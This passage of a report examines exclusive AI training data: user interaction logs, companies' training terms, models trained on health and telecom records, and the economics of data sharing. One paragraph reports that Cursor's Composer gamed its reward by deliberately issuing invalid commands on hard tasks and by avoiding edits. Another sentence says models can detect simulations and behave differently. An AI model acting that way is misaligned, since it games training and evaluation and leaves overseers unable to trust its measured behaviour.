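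Owners benefit most when their archives are large, current and hard to replace. Reddit and the main newspapers can negotiate directly or afford to sue. The owner of a small blog has little bargaining power because a developer can easily do without any one blog. Such an owner would depend on schemes such as Cloudflare's to collect small sums from many buyers.

Many sites ban Common Crawl and the Internet Archive to keep AI companies from using their copies, but the bans also affect researchers. More than 10,000 articles have cited Common Crawl, many of them unrelated to AI. Longpre and colleagues worry that academic and non-commercial users will lose the most. Leading laboratories can replace the missing pages with licences, but university groups usually can't.

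Public-domain and openly licensed text is a partial solution, since no owner can withdraw it. As a rough estimate from the audit of how much the web contains, government, academic and encyclopedia sites supply 7% to 10% of the tokens in the three collections. Applied to Epoch AI's 100 trillion tokens of good text, that share would be 7 to 10 trillion tokens, or half to three-quarters of the unique text that trained Beam. The true amount could be much smaller, because many academic sites keep their rights, or larger, because some blogs and much code carry open licences. Such a collection could support a capable model, but it would contain little journalism and few everyday conversations.

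ROSS could use about ten million judgments, which nobody owns, and its search engine didn't need to display anything else. But it lacked examples of which passage answers which question, and the most convenient ones were in Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters has used those headnotes to train its own AI search product.

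## Interaction logs held by platforms and software products

Platforms and software companies hold unpublished records of how people use their products. Chatbots store conversations, code editors record which suggestions a programmer keeps, workplace software stores messages, and video and search services record what people watch or click. These logs show how people work and whether a result satisfied them, which published text rarely does. They could fill some of the gaps in training data, and rivals can't collect them with a crawler.

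### From a keystroke to a model update

The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and, if it is confident enough, shows the edit as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns the responses into training:

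1. The model reads the code around the cursor and either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. Its choices are partly random, so it tries different things in similar situations.
2. The programmer presses Tab or carries on typing.
3. A program gives the choice a reward. In the simplified example that Cursor published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0.
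4. As in other reinforcement learning, the training program makes rewarded choices more likely and penalised ones less likely.
5. Cursor sends the updated model to its users and starts again. Releasing a model and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The sizes of the rewards determine when the model speaks up. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

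0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor found that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one it replaced, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would still accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. The logs mainly taught the model when not to make a suggestion. That improves the product without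 necessarily improving the code the model writes, and Cursor published no test of coding ability alongside these figures.

The method works only with fresh data, because the calculation in step 4 assumes that the model being updated made the choices. Cursor therefore has to collect new responses after each update. A company that bought an old archive of accepted and rejected suggestions could not use it this way, so the advantage comes from having many users now. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor gets 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need six to eight days to collect as many.

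### Learning from longer tasks

Cursor has since used the same approach on Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of coding tests on it and releases it if the results haven't got worse.

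Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These are small improvements from a large operation, and the company doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of users.

Developers already train coding models on simulated projects, so logs have to offer something that simulations lack. According to Jackson and colleagues, a simulation can reproduce the computer well but does a poor job of reproducing the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says simulations have another weakness, because models can sometimes tell they are in one and behave differently.

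Training on real users' interactions can also teach a model bad habits. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when a task looked too hard, which let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

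### Reading a person's reaction

Chatbots have no Tab key, so a developer has to infer from a conversation whether an answer was any good. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the next message. One example is a user who complains, "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the same model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer:

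signal = log(probability given the complaint) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the model gave the first word of a rambling answer a probability of 0.5, but gives it only 0.05 after seeing the complaint. The signal is about −2.3, so training makes that word less likely in similar cases. Neither a person nor a second model has to grade the answer.

Learning from users' reactions works only if those reactions are right. Programmers can run suggested code and see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may thank it for a wrong answer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and mixing in independently verified outcomes where possible.

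Its researchers also see promise in learning from actions, which people don't perform out of politeness. A shopper who gives up on an assistant doesn't buy anything, and a returned item or cancelled booking reveals a mistake that the shopper couldn't see at the time. Actions still need careful interpretation. If someone skips two search results and clicks the third, the third probably looked better than the first two, but the page may not have been good. Likewise, someone may watch a video to the end only because nothing better was on offer.

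Even a clear signal can reward the wrong behaviour. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, originally optimised its coding assistant Copilot for the highest acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says it realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many characters programmers accept and keep, and reports a 20% increase on that measure for its new model.

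Any developer can copy these methods. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of Cursor's process, built on the open-source coding assistant Continue. This version counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so if a programmer pauses to think, the model may be trained to treat a good suggestion as a bad one. Averaging over many users removes some of this noise, so a developer with few users is left with more of it.

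### What companies' terms allow

Most companies train on consumers' conversations by default but exclude those of business customers. The table summarises the terms at six of the largest companies, using GitHub Copilot's terms for Microsoft.

| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default, including on data from its programming interface (API) |
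| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the setting is on | No training unless the customer opts in or submits feedback |
| Google | Trains on Gemini chats while "Keep Activity" is on | No training on Gemini data from managed Workspace accounts by default |
| Meta | May use requests to its Muse agent unless the user opts out | Wider terms for business accounts on hold since November 2026 |
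| xAI | Logged-in users can choose | Retains no code for customers with zero-retention agreements |
| Microsoft (GitHub Copilot) | Trains on Free, Pro and Pro+ use unless the user opts out | No training on Business or Enterprise use |

Anthropic is one of two of these companies that recently changed their defaults. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as a choice for users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of users who turned the setting on. Anthropic keeps data from users who allow training for five years, and other users' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which covers changes up to July 2026, confirms that users still control the setting.

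GitHub made a similar change on 24 April 2026. The data it now collects includes accepted and edited suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and how people move through a project. GitHub says it doesn't train on private projects "at rest", meaning code that is only being stored. But when a programmer uses Copilot on a private project, the code Copilot processes counts as interaction data, and GitHub can train on it unless the programmer has opted out.

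Opting out of training doesn't always cover feedback. A rated conversation is especially useful to a developer because it contains both an answer and a person's judgement of it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users can exclude their future chats, but if they rate a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if a user who has turned off Keep Activity sends feedback, Google can use it together with the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files. Google's settings also don't stop the company from using chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

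Google can combine chats with other records. If users connect the relevant services, Gemini can draw on their Search and YouTube history and the pages they have open in Chrome. The fact-checking site PolitiFact describes a California lawsuit that accuses Google of giving Gemini access to private emails by default, in breach of a state wiretapping law. Meta doesn't train on private messages between people, but its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), as updated in March 2026, says the company may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features.

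Outsiders know least about xAI, the maker of Grok, now also called SpaceXAI. Its terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policies, let logged-in users choose whether the company trains on their content. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing which usage data it trains on. In July 2026 a security researcher found that the company's coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading customers' entire projects. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company promised to delete everything, but customers had no clear way to check that it had. Axios doesn't report that SpaceXAI trained on the files, but the case shows that a coding tool can collect far more than a record of the user's requests.

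Meta met more resistance when it tried to extend its rights. New terms planned for 30 October 2026 would have required business accounts to let Meta "use any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" to train and improve its products. Publishers that depend on Facebook and Instagram for readers would have had to give Meta the permission that many of them refuse to AI crawlers. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, reports that Meta postponed the change, removed the word "train" and limited the terms to advertising and business products. A Norwegian court then suspended the terms in a case backed by 180 media companies, the British competition authority said it would investigate, and Meta put the whole update on hold.

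### Keeping rivals away from the records

Product companies hold interaction logs because they deal with users directly, and they also limit what others can take from their products. In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, barred outside software from copying messages in bulk through Slack's programming interface and from using them to train language models. This makes it hard for an outside AI company to use a customer's messages, even if the customer agrees. GitHub says it won't share Copilot interaction data with outside AI model providers, so a developer whose model runs inside Copilot doesn't automatically learn from the people using it.

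AI agents could give developers a way around this. Meta's Muse agent works in a browser on Meta's own computers, so it can act on other companies' websites at a user's request. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can use requests to its models by default. In principle, an agent that books tables and buys clothes could give its developer a record of how people make such choices. Meta says it is working on a confidential version whose activity it can't see.

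Some websites have started to restrict AI agents. Resy, a restaurant booking service, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Amazon has blocked outside AI agents from its store, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity over an agent that shops there for customers. Some of these companies have reasons unrelated to training data. Resy has to stop software from grabbing scarce tables, and Amazon earns money from advertisements that an agent wouldn't look at. Whatever the motive, these restrictions keep the record of each purchase or booking with the company that runs the site.

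Users can sometimes move their records to another service. Google lets people import chats from other AI services into Gemini and treats them like any other saved activity, so it may train on them if Keep Activity is on. Courts can also force companies to share logs. A US court ordered Google to give competitors some of its search click data. But neither route gives a rival a continuing supply of user reactions to the rival's own model, which Cursor's method requires.

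### Records of people at work

Developers give up much of the data they most need when they promise not to train on business accounts. A personal chatbot account may contain recipes, homework and an occasional contract, whereas a bank's account would contain its analysts' work.

A company can instead record its own staff, as Microsoft has done with Copilot. GitHub spent a year adding interaction data from Microsoft employees to its training and reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It plans to add data from GitHub's employees too. GitHub doesn't give the size of the improvement or the baseline model, but it found the result good enough to extend the collection to millions of people outside the company.

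Records of Microsoft's staff at work are mostly useful for teaching a model to write software. A developer that wants records of auditors or nurses would need an employer in that field to agree, or would have to buy the records of a closed business, as some buyers already do with defunct startups' code. Another source is professionals who use personal accounts at work, which their employers may not know about. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, cover coding sessions on personal plans, and those sessions may contain an employer's code.

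Retention promises can also change. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping data from those models for 30 days, even for several business customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic said it kept the data for safety work, which isn't the same as training on it. But the retention terms for those customers now depended on which model they used.

### Does usage data feed on itself?

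Technology companies often describe a "data flywheel", in which more users produce more logs, the logs improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. If this effect were strong enough, an early lead would keep growing and a new company could not catch up.

Cursor's logs did improve its product, which supports the middle step. The first step is weaker than it sounds, because opt-outs, business exclusions and ambiguous reactions make the supply of usable logs grow more slowly than use. Nobody has published a measurement of the last step, in which a better product leads to more use. Cursor describes 10- to 100-fold increases in the use of coding models, but better underlying models alone could explain that growth.

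The gains also have a natural limit. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is sometimes too little information to know what a programmer will do next, so even a perfect model would have to guess. As a model approaches that limit, more logs can't raise its acceptance rate much further. *Learning through Discernment* leaves open why its model's learning faded and whether a model can keep learning from its users over a long period.

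A large user base matters more for training a model than for testing a change to it. Suppose users keep 80% of a model's code edits, and an update raises that share by 2.28%, to nearly 82%. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a company would need roughly 8,000 edits from each version to detect the difference, which a fairly small product could collect. Training needs far more data, because each user's reaction to an edit provides little information about how to change billions of parameters.

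The loop can also preserve a model's mistakes. If a model wrongly stops making a certain kind of suggestion, users can no longer react to it, so the company collects no new evidence of the mistake. Adding some randomness to the model's choices helps, but it also means showing users more bad suggestions.

### Better products or better general models?

OpenAI says conversations improve its models' "general capabilities and safety", and Anthropic expects chats and coding sessions to improve coding, analysis and reasoning. Neither has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without users' data. They risked annoying customers by changing defaults, which suggests that they consider the data valuable, though some of that value may come from other uses, such as Anthropic's plan to use it for detecting scams and abuse.

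Several developers have built strong general models with little or no interaction data. Anthropic was already one of the leading laboratories when it trained only on the chats of people who had opted in. Microsoft AI generally kept data from Microsoft's products out of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining. Cursor's model got its general programming ability from another developer's pretraining. According to Sequoia Capital, Cursor started with an openly available model and used its logs to specialise it around the way people use the product.

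Coding logs are the most likely exception because they record long tasks with results that users can check, the kind of data that AI developers also pay suppliers to create. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on Codex conversations. If models' coding skills carry over to other work, the companies with the most popular coding tools could gain an advantage well beyond programming.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose programmers may write code quite differently from everyone else. Training on interactions from one group suits the model to that group, so an organisation with unusual ways of working might gain more from a model trained on its own records than any outside developer would.

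## Models trained on health and telecom records

Hospitals and phone operators hold records that web crawlers cannot reach, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, call histories and fault logs. Researchers have trained models on these records and sometimes tested general models on the same tasks. The results help show whether exclusive data gives its holder an ability others lack.

### Predicting a patient's next event

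The largest published study comes from Epic, whose software many American hospitals use to keep patient records. Epic's Cosmos database combines the records of patients at 310 health systems, with identifying details removed. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models called Comet, trained on the records of 118 million of these patients. Epic has since renamed the models Curiosity.

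Comet works like a language model, with medical events in place of words. Its training data contained 115 billion events (visits, diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and so on), which came to 151 billion tokens. It learned to predict the next event in each patient's history and trained on no ordinary text. To estimate someone's risk of a stroke, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the patient's record up to the present.
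2. It generates a next event, adds it to the record and continues until it has simulated, for example, two years.
3. It repeats the simulation many times, with different random choices.
4. The share of simulated futures that contain a stroke is the estimated risk.

The same simulations also estimate the chance of a hospital stay or a new diagnosis, so nobody has to train a separate model for each question.

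Before the main runs, the team trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four computation budgets. The best model size and the best amount of data both grew with roughly the square root of computation, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for text. But the best ratio for medical events was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. At that ratio, the roughly 136 billion training tokens from Cosmos are enough for a model with 136 million parameters. The largest final model, Comet-L, has 1 billion parameters and processed 1.7 trillion tokens, so it must have gone through the records about twelve times.

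By this measure, even Cosmos has too little data. It already covers about as many patients as there are people in the United States, so it could grow much larger only through longer or more detailed patient histories.

Error fell steadily as the models and their training runs grew, and models with lower error made better predictions on nearly every medical task the team checked. The researchers also compared Comet with specialised models they trained separately for each of 78 tasks. They mostly used AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had the event than to one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

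Comet-L matched or beat the best specialised model on most tasks. It scored 0.770 on predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days, against 0.717 for the specialised model. It also did better on four of five predictions about flare-ups of chronic illness, such as asthma attacks. But it did worse on every diagnosis among patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why.

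Comet had the better ranking score on only one of six predictions of new disease, though it did better on all six by a measure more suited to rare events. The method may partly explain the ranking scores. The team ran 60 simulations per patient, so the smallest risk above zero that Comet could report was 1.7%, while each of the six diseases affected fewer than 1.5% of patients.

Most of the researchers work for Epic, and the test patients came from Cosmos. The specialised models had also learned from Cosmos records, so the study doesn't show how a general model would have done. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, twenty healthcare organisations are now working to validate Curiosity.

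### A test on another country's patients

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a much smaller model with 2.2 million parameters. It was trained on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running health study, and has passed a test outside the UK. The model uses a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking to predict which of more than 1,000 diseases will come next and when.

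The team then ran the unchanged model on registry records of 1.93 million Danes. The average ranking score was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for British participants, even though the Danish records had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. (These scores compare people of the same age and sex, so they aren't comparable with Comet's.) Much of what the model learned from British records evidently holds in Denmark. That limits the value of exclusive control of one country's records, because a rival with another country's records could probably learn many of the same patterns.

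Delphi-2M also learned patterns that hold only in its data. UK Biobank has no hospital records for some participants and periods. Because hospitals make most diagnoses of septicaemia, the model predicted it at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital record. The volunteers were also whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. A single blood test predicted diabetes better than the model did.

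In another experiment, the team used Delphi-2M to generate synthetic patients and trained a second model on those alone. It scored 0.74 on real patients, three points below the original. Anyone who can generate enough output from a model trained on records may therefore be able to reproduce most of its ability without seeing a real record. Epic controls access to both its data and its model, Curiosity. Epic (2026) says researchers can query Curiosity but can't extract records from it.

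### General models on the same tasks

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at New York University trained a model called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes from the university's hospitals, mixed with 627 billion tokens of web text. They compared it with general models on five predictions, including whether a patient would return within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. The version of Lang1 with 1 billion parameters had an average score of 0.852. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters and no training on the hospital's cases, averaged 0.725, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.595.

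After pretraining on billions of tokens of notes, Lang1 did about as well as guessing. It reached its score only after the team fine-tuned it on past cases with known outcomes. A general model with 70 billion parameters improved to 0.805 when the team tuned it on the same cases. The outcomes seem to have been the most valuable part of the records, although the notes helped too. For readmission, pretraining raised the score by nearly five points compared with starting from an untrained model.

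The hospital that owns the data produced this result, and both named general models date from 2025 or earlier. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*. They gave it short written descriptions of cancer patients and asked how long each would live. For comparison, they trained conventional statistical models on records from the same hospitals.

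GPT-5.6-Sol's estimates were often close. In one group of lung cancer patients, its average error was 2.35 years, against 2.16 for the trained model. For prostate cancer in the same collection, its error was smaller than the trained model's, at 5.52 years against 6.58. These results probably don't come from memorised cases, because it also did fairly well on private records from Providence, an American hospital group. But it was worse than the trained model at working out which patients would die sooner, for all five cancers in both collections. General models seem to predict the usual course of a disease well, while models trained on the records are better at telling patients apart.

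A Berlin study found that a general model did as well overall as one pretrained on health records. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) turned patients' medical codes into plain text and used a general model from Alibaba to convert the text into lists of numbers. They then trained a simple classifier on the numbers for each task. Across 15 tasks with Stanford patients, this method and a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford records both scored 0.769. A third method, which mainly counted the codes in each record, scored 0.777.

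| Test | General model | Record-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, five hospital tasks, no tuning of the general model | 0.725 | 0.852 |
| The same tasks, smaller general model tuned on the hospital's cases | 0.805 | 0.852 |
| Hegselmann and colleagues, 15 tasks at Stanford | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| The same models, 25 outcomes in UK Biobank | 0.751 | 0.736 |
| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, ranking prostate cancer patients by survival | 0.75 | 0.82 |

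Other 2026 studies also found small gaps or none. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2026), general models ranked patients with brain haemorrhage by risk about as well as a conventional model, but their risk estimates were less reliable. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), an open model tuned on hospital notes slightly outperformed GPT-5. The researchers made the training questions from old admissions, using earlier notes for the question and later ones for the answer, which any hospital with an archive could do.

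Training on patient records therefore gives models an advantage on some medical tasks. Comet can't answer a question in English, and none of these studies reports that health records made a model better at anything outside medicine.

Clinical notes could still matter to general models because there are so many of them. If each of the 310 health systems in Cosmos had as many notes as New York University's hospitals, the total would be about 25 trillion tokens, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That estimate is generous, and much of the text is autofilled or copied from earlier notes.

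### Who holds patient records

| Holder | What it has | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Software companies such as Epic | Records pooled from many hospitals | In Cosmos, only health systems that contribute their own |
| Hospital groups | Notes, test results and outcomes for their own patients | Their own staff and chosen partners |
| National health services and registries | Diagnoses and deaths for whole populations | Approved researchers, often only on the state's own secure computers |
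| Research studies such as UK Biobank | Volunteers' answers, linked to their medical records | Researchers whose projects the study approves |
| Insurers | Bills with codes for diagnoses and treatments | Their own staff, and buyers where the insurer sells de-identified extracts |

Cosmos grows because Epic requires any hospital that wants the data to contribute its own. Advocate Health (2026), an American hospital group, joined in February. Cosmos now covers 320 million patients and 23 billion visits, according to Fierce Healthcare. Waxler and colleagues counted 16.3 billion visits in August 2025.

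AI companies mostly get access to these records through partnerships. Five of the Comet researchers work for Microsoft, and Microsoft also led the survival study with Providence. A partner doesn't necessarily get a copy of the records, and Epic says only contributors can use Cosmos and the products built on it.

Privacy law is one reason these records aren't pooled. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lets hospitals share records without each patient's consent once they have removed identifying details. The EU's data protection law treats health data as a special category, which organisations may use only with explicit consent or on a few other legal grounds, including some kinds of research. Some countries also restrict sending personal data abroad. Jiang and colleagues warn that even after a note has been de-identified, a language model may be able to work out whom it describes.

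Many hospitals keep notes on their own computers, which are often too weak to tune a large model. *Automatic Cardiac Risk Management Classification using large-context Electronic Patients Health Records* (2026) describes a small custom model built to work within this limit. On a task in a language other than English, it beat general models that had no extra training. A larger hospital can go further, as with Lang1, which cost about $180,000 to train at cloud prices.

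Incompatible formats are the other obstacle. Hegselmann and colleagues found that the Stanford model recognised only 7,969 of the 50,702 medical codes in UK Biobank, or 16%. The Danish test of Delphi-2M required converting older diagnoses from one international coding system to another. Epic largely avoids the problem because the hospitals in Cosmos all use its software. Turning codes into text, as the Berlin team did, also avoids the problem and lets a general model read records from any hospital. But the general model was much slower, taking nearly 22 hours to process the Stanford test data, while the record-trained model took six minutes.

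### Telecom standards and the industry's leaderboard

Telecom data falls into three groups. Technical standards, which specify how phones and masts communicate, are mostly public. The two exclusive groups are the network performance logs kept by operators and equipment makers, and the records operators hold of each subscriber's calls and movements.

GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, publishes tests of how well AI models perform on telecom tasks. When it announced version 2.0 of these tests, general frontier models still led overall, though a Google model that AT&T had tuned came first on one important task. Specialised models have since overtaken the general ones. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the GSMA leaderboard scores used in the table. The leaderboard's seven tests cover standards, radio software, wireless mathematics, fault diagnosis and reading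 technical tables. The last column leaves out the table-reading test because the team ran its own model on an easier version.

| Model | Main source of telecom training data | Average of seven tests | Average without table reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| TelecomGPT-R1-27B | Public telecom material | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| OTel-LLM-8.3B-QnA (AT&T and partners) | Telecom documents and questions | 86.0% | 90.0% |
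| TeleLLM (China Telecom) | Not stated | 75.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | None specific to telecom | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| Large Telecom Model (SoftBank) | SoftBank's network data and expertise | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | None specific to telecom | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | None specific to telecom | 71.9% | 77.7% |

The Japanese operator SoftBank (2025) trained its model on its own network data and know-how built up over many years. SoftBank (2026) calls the result top-tier and credits it to those assets. On this leaderboard, however, the model is about level with general models and well behind a model trained on material that anyone can collect. The tests may not measure what SoftBank's data is good for, since few questions depend on how one company's network behaves.

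Wang and colleagues also asked strong general models, including GPT-5.4, to explain the answers to questions about which committee is responsible for a given mobile standard. Even when given the correct answer, the models produced a valid explanation for only about half the questions. When the team supplied the missing fact from the standards, it got at least one valid explanation for every question. The models lacked knowledge of public documents, a gap any developer can fill.

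Specialised training also seems to help larger models less. In *OTel*, Tavakkoli, Diamos and colleagues (2026) tuned 17 open language models on questions drawn from public telecom documents. Scores rose by 7 to 9 points for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, but by only 3 to 6 points for those with 12 billion or more. The larger models started with higher scores, so they had less room to improve.

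The leading scores probably overstate practical skill. TelecomGPT-R1 scored 99% on fault questions that have much the same form as those it was trained on, and its team removed only exact matches. OTel's leaderboard entry was trained on a broader mixture of questions than its team published, so outsiders can't tell how much came from public sources. The general models in the table are also no longer the newest.

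### Logs of how networks run

Repairing a live network is harder for general models than answering questions about standards. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on material that the Chinese equipment maker ZTE drew from product manuals and from faults in commercial networks. The models scored above 90% at identifying what an engineer was asking for, but only about 30% at producing a solution. ZTE's software agents wrote the reference solutions, and ZTE kept only those that improved a real network. Training on private logs might close this gap, but the paper reports no model that closed it this way.

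Cisco, which makes network equipment, has trained two such models on measurements from about 4,500 working wireless networks. The models, described in *APEX* (Pradhan, Bahadori and Amini, 2026), predict failures in the service that gives devices their network addresses. The larger one had 18% less error than the best general forecasting model tested. Like Epic, Cisco supplies many organisations, so it can learn from more networks than any one customer runs. But Cisco chose the test and owns the data, and the comparison was with general forecasting models, not frontier language models.

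An advantage from logs may also be hard to transfer to other settings. *A Family of Open Time-Series Foundation Models for the Radio Access Network* (2026) describes earlier models of mobile network data as closely tied to one operating environment, so engineers must keep retraining them as conditions change. Logs are also commercially sensitive. SoftBank (2026) now trains its model partly on synthetic data made with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the result.

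On this evidence, network logs can help a company run networks, but the data's owners reported the gains and nobody outside has confirmed them. None of the results suggests that telecom data makes a model better at other work.

### Calls, locations and the law

Subscriber records are the most exclusive telecom data and the hardest to use. In *From Mobile Data to Business Insights* (2026), each entry contains a code for the user, a latitude and longitude, and a time to the nearest second. A long series of one user's entries shows where that person lives, works and sleeps. Companies can use this data to study how crowds move or to predict where a person will go next, and public text contains nothing comparable.

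Section 222 of the US Communications Act limits what phone operators may do with "customer proprietary network information", which includes whom a customer called, when, for how long and from where. An operator may use identifiable records to provide the service they came from, but needs the customer's approval for most other purposes, and express prior authorisation for call location. The rules are looser for combined figures that identify nobody. Providing the service probably includes training a model to find faults in the phone network, but not training a general model for sale.

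Under the EU's stricter ePrivacy Directive of 2002, operators must erase or anonymise data about a call once they no longer need it to carry the call or bill for it, unless the customer agrees to certain other uses. They may use more detailed location data only with consent or in anonymous form. Replacing names with codes doesn't make the data anonymous, because a few places and times can identify someone. A European operator therefore can't simply keep years of identifiable location records in case they become useful for training.

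Researchers who use such data make it less precise. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) replaces the position of each mast with a square 500 metres wide, partly to protect privacy. The paper studies federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. Both methods make records safer to use, but the squares also remove some of the detail that only the operator had.

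## Economic studies and court-ordered sharing of data

The owners of health and network records have gained an advantage mostly in their own fields. Economists have long studied whether such an advantage lasts, and their best measurements come from web search, where Google has led for two decades. American and European authorities have both ordered Google to share search data with its competitors.

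### Data that many companies can use at once

Economists call data nonrival because, unlike oil, it isn't used up when a company uses it. If ten carmakers each record a million miles of driving and pool the recordings, each can train on ten million miles without losing its own data. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, conclude that society may therefore gain when many companies use the same data, even after allowing for people's privacy.

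Companies may still refuse to share data because a competitor could use it to replace them. Jones and Tonetti expect companies to hoard their data, which wastes much of its value. They propose giving consumers ownership of their own data. A driver could then sell the same records to several carmakers and weigh each sale against the loss of privacy. In their model, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. Regulators have so far preferred to deal with the company that already holds the records.

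### When a lead lasts

Hoarded data protects a company only if rivals can't reach the same quality without it. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways companies improve their products by learning from customers. In across-user learning, a company pools what it learns from everyone, as Cursor does when it uses one programmer's rejection of a suggestion to change what all the others see. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one person, as when a chatbot remembers that a user wants short answers. Across-user learning helps a company win new customers, while within-user learning mainly makes existing customers reluctant to leave.

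The shape of the learning curve also matters. If a product stops improving after a million customer records, a newcomer catches up once it has a million. If every tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data stays equally far behind however much both collect. Customers' expectations matter too, because people who expect the leader to stay ahead will choose it now and give it the data that keeps it ahead.

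In a policy article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright argue that the effect is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect, such as that of a telephone system, which becomes more valuable with every subscriber. They also warn that forcing companies to share data can leave customers worse off, because a company has less reason to attract users with low early prices if it must share what it learns from them.

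### What more search data is worth

Microsoft gave Allcott, Castillo and colleagues internal logs from its search engine, Bing, which let them estimate a learning curve directly in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year, followed each one for the next twelve months, and measured quality by how often people clicked the top result.

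A simple comparison of early and late searches would mislead, because the people who look up a news event on the first day differ from those who look it up a month later. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in clicking that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. Their fitted formula for the click rate after n searches for the same term is:

click rate = 0.181 + 0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

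| Searches for the same term | Predicted click rate | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | |
| 10 | 19.5% | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 21.0% | 1.6 points |
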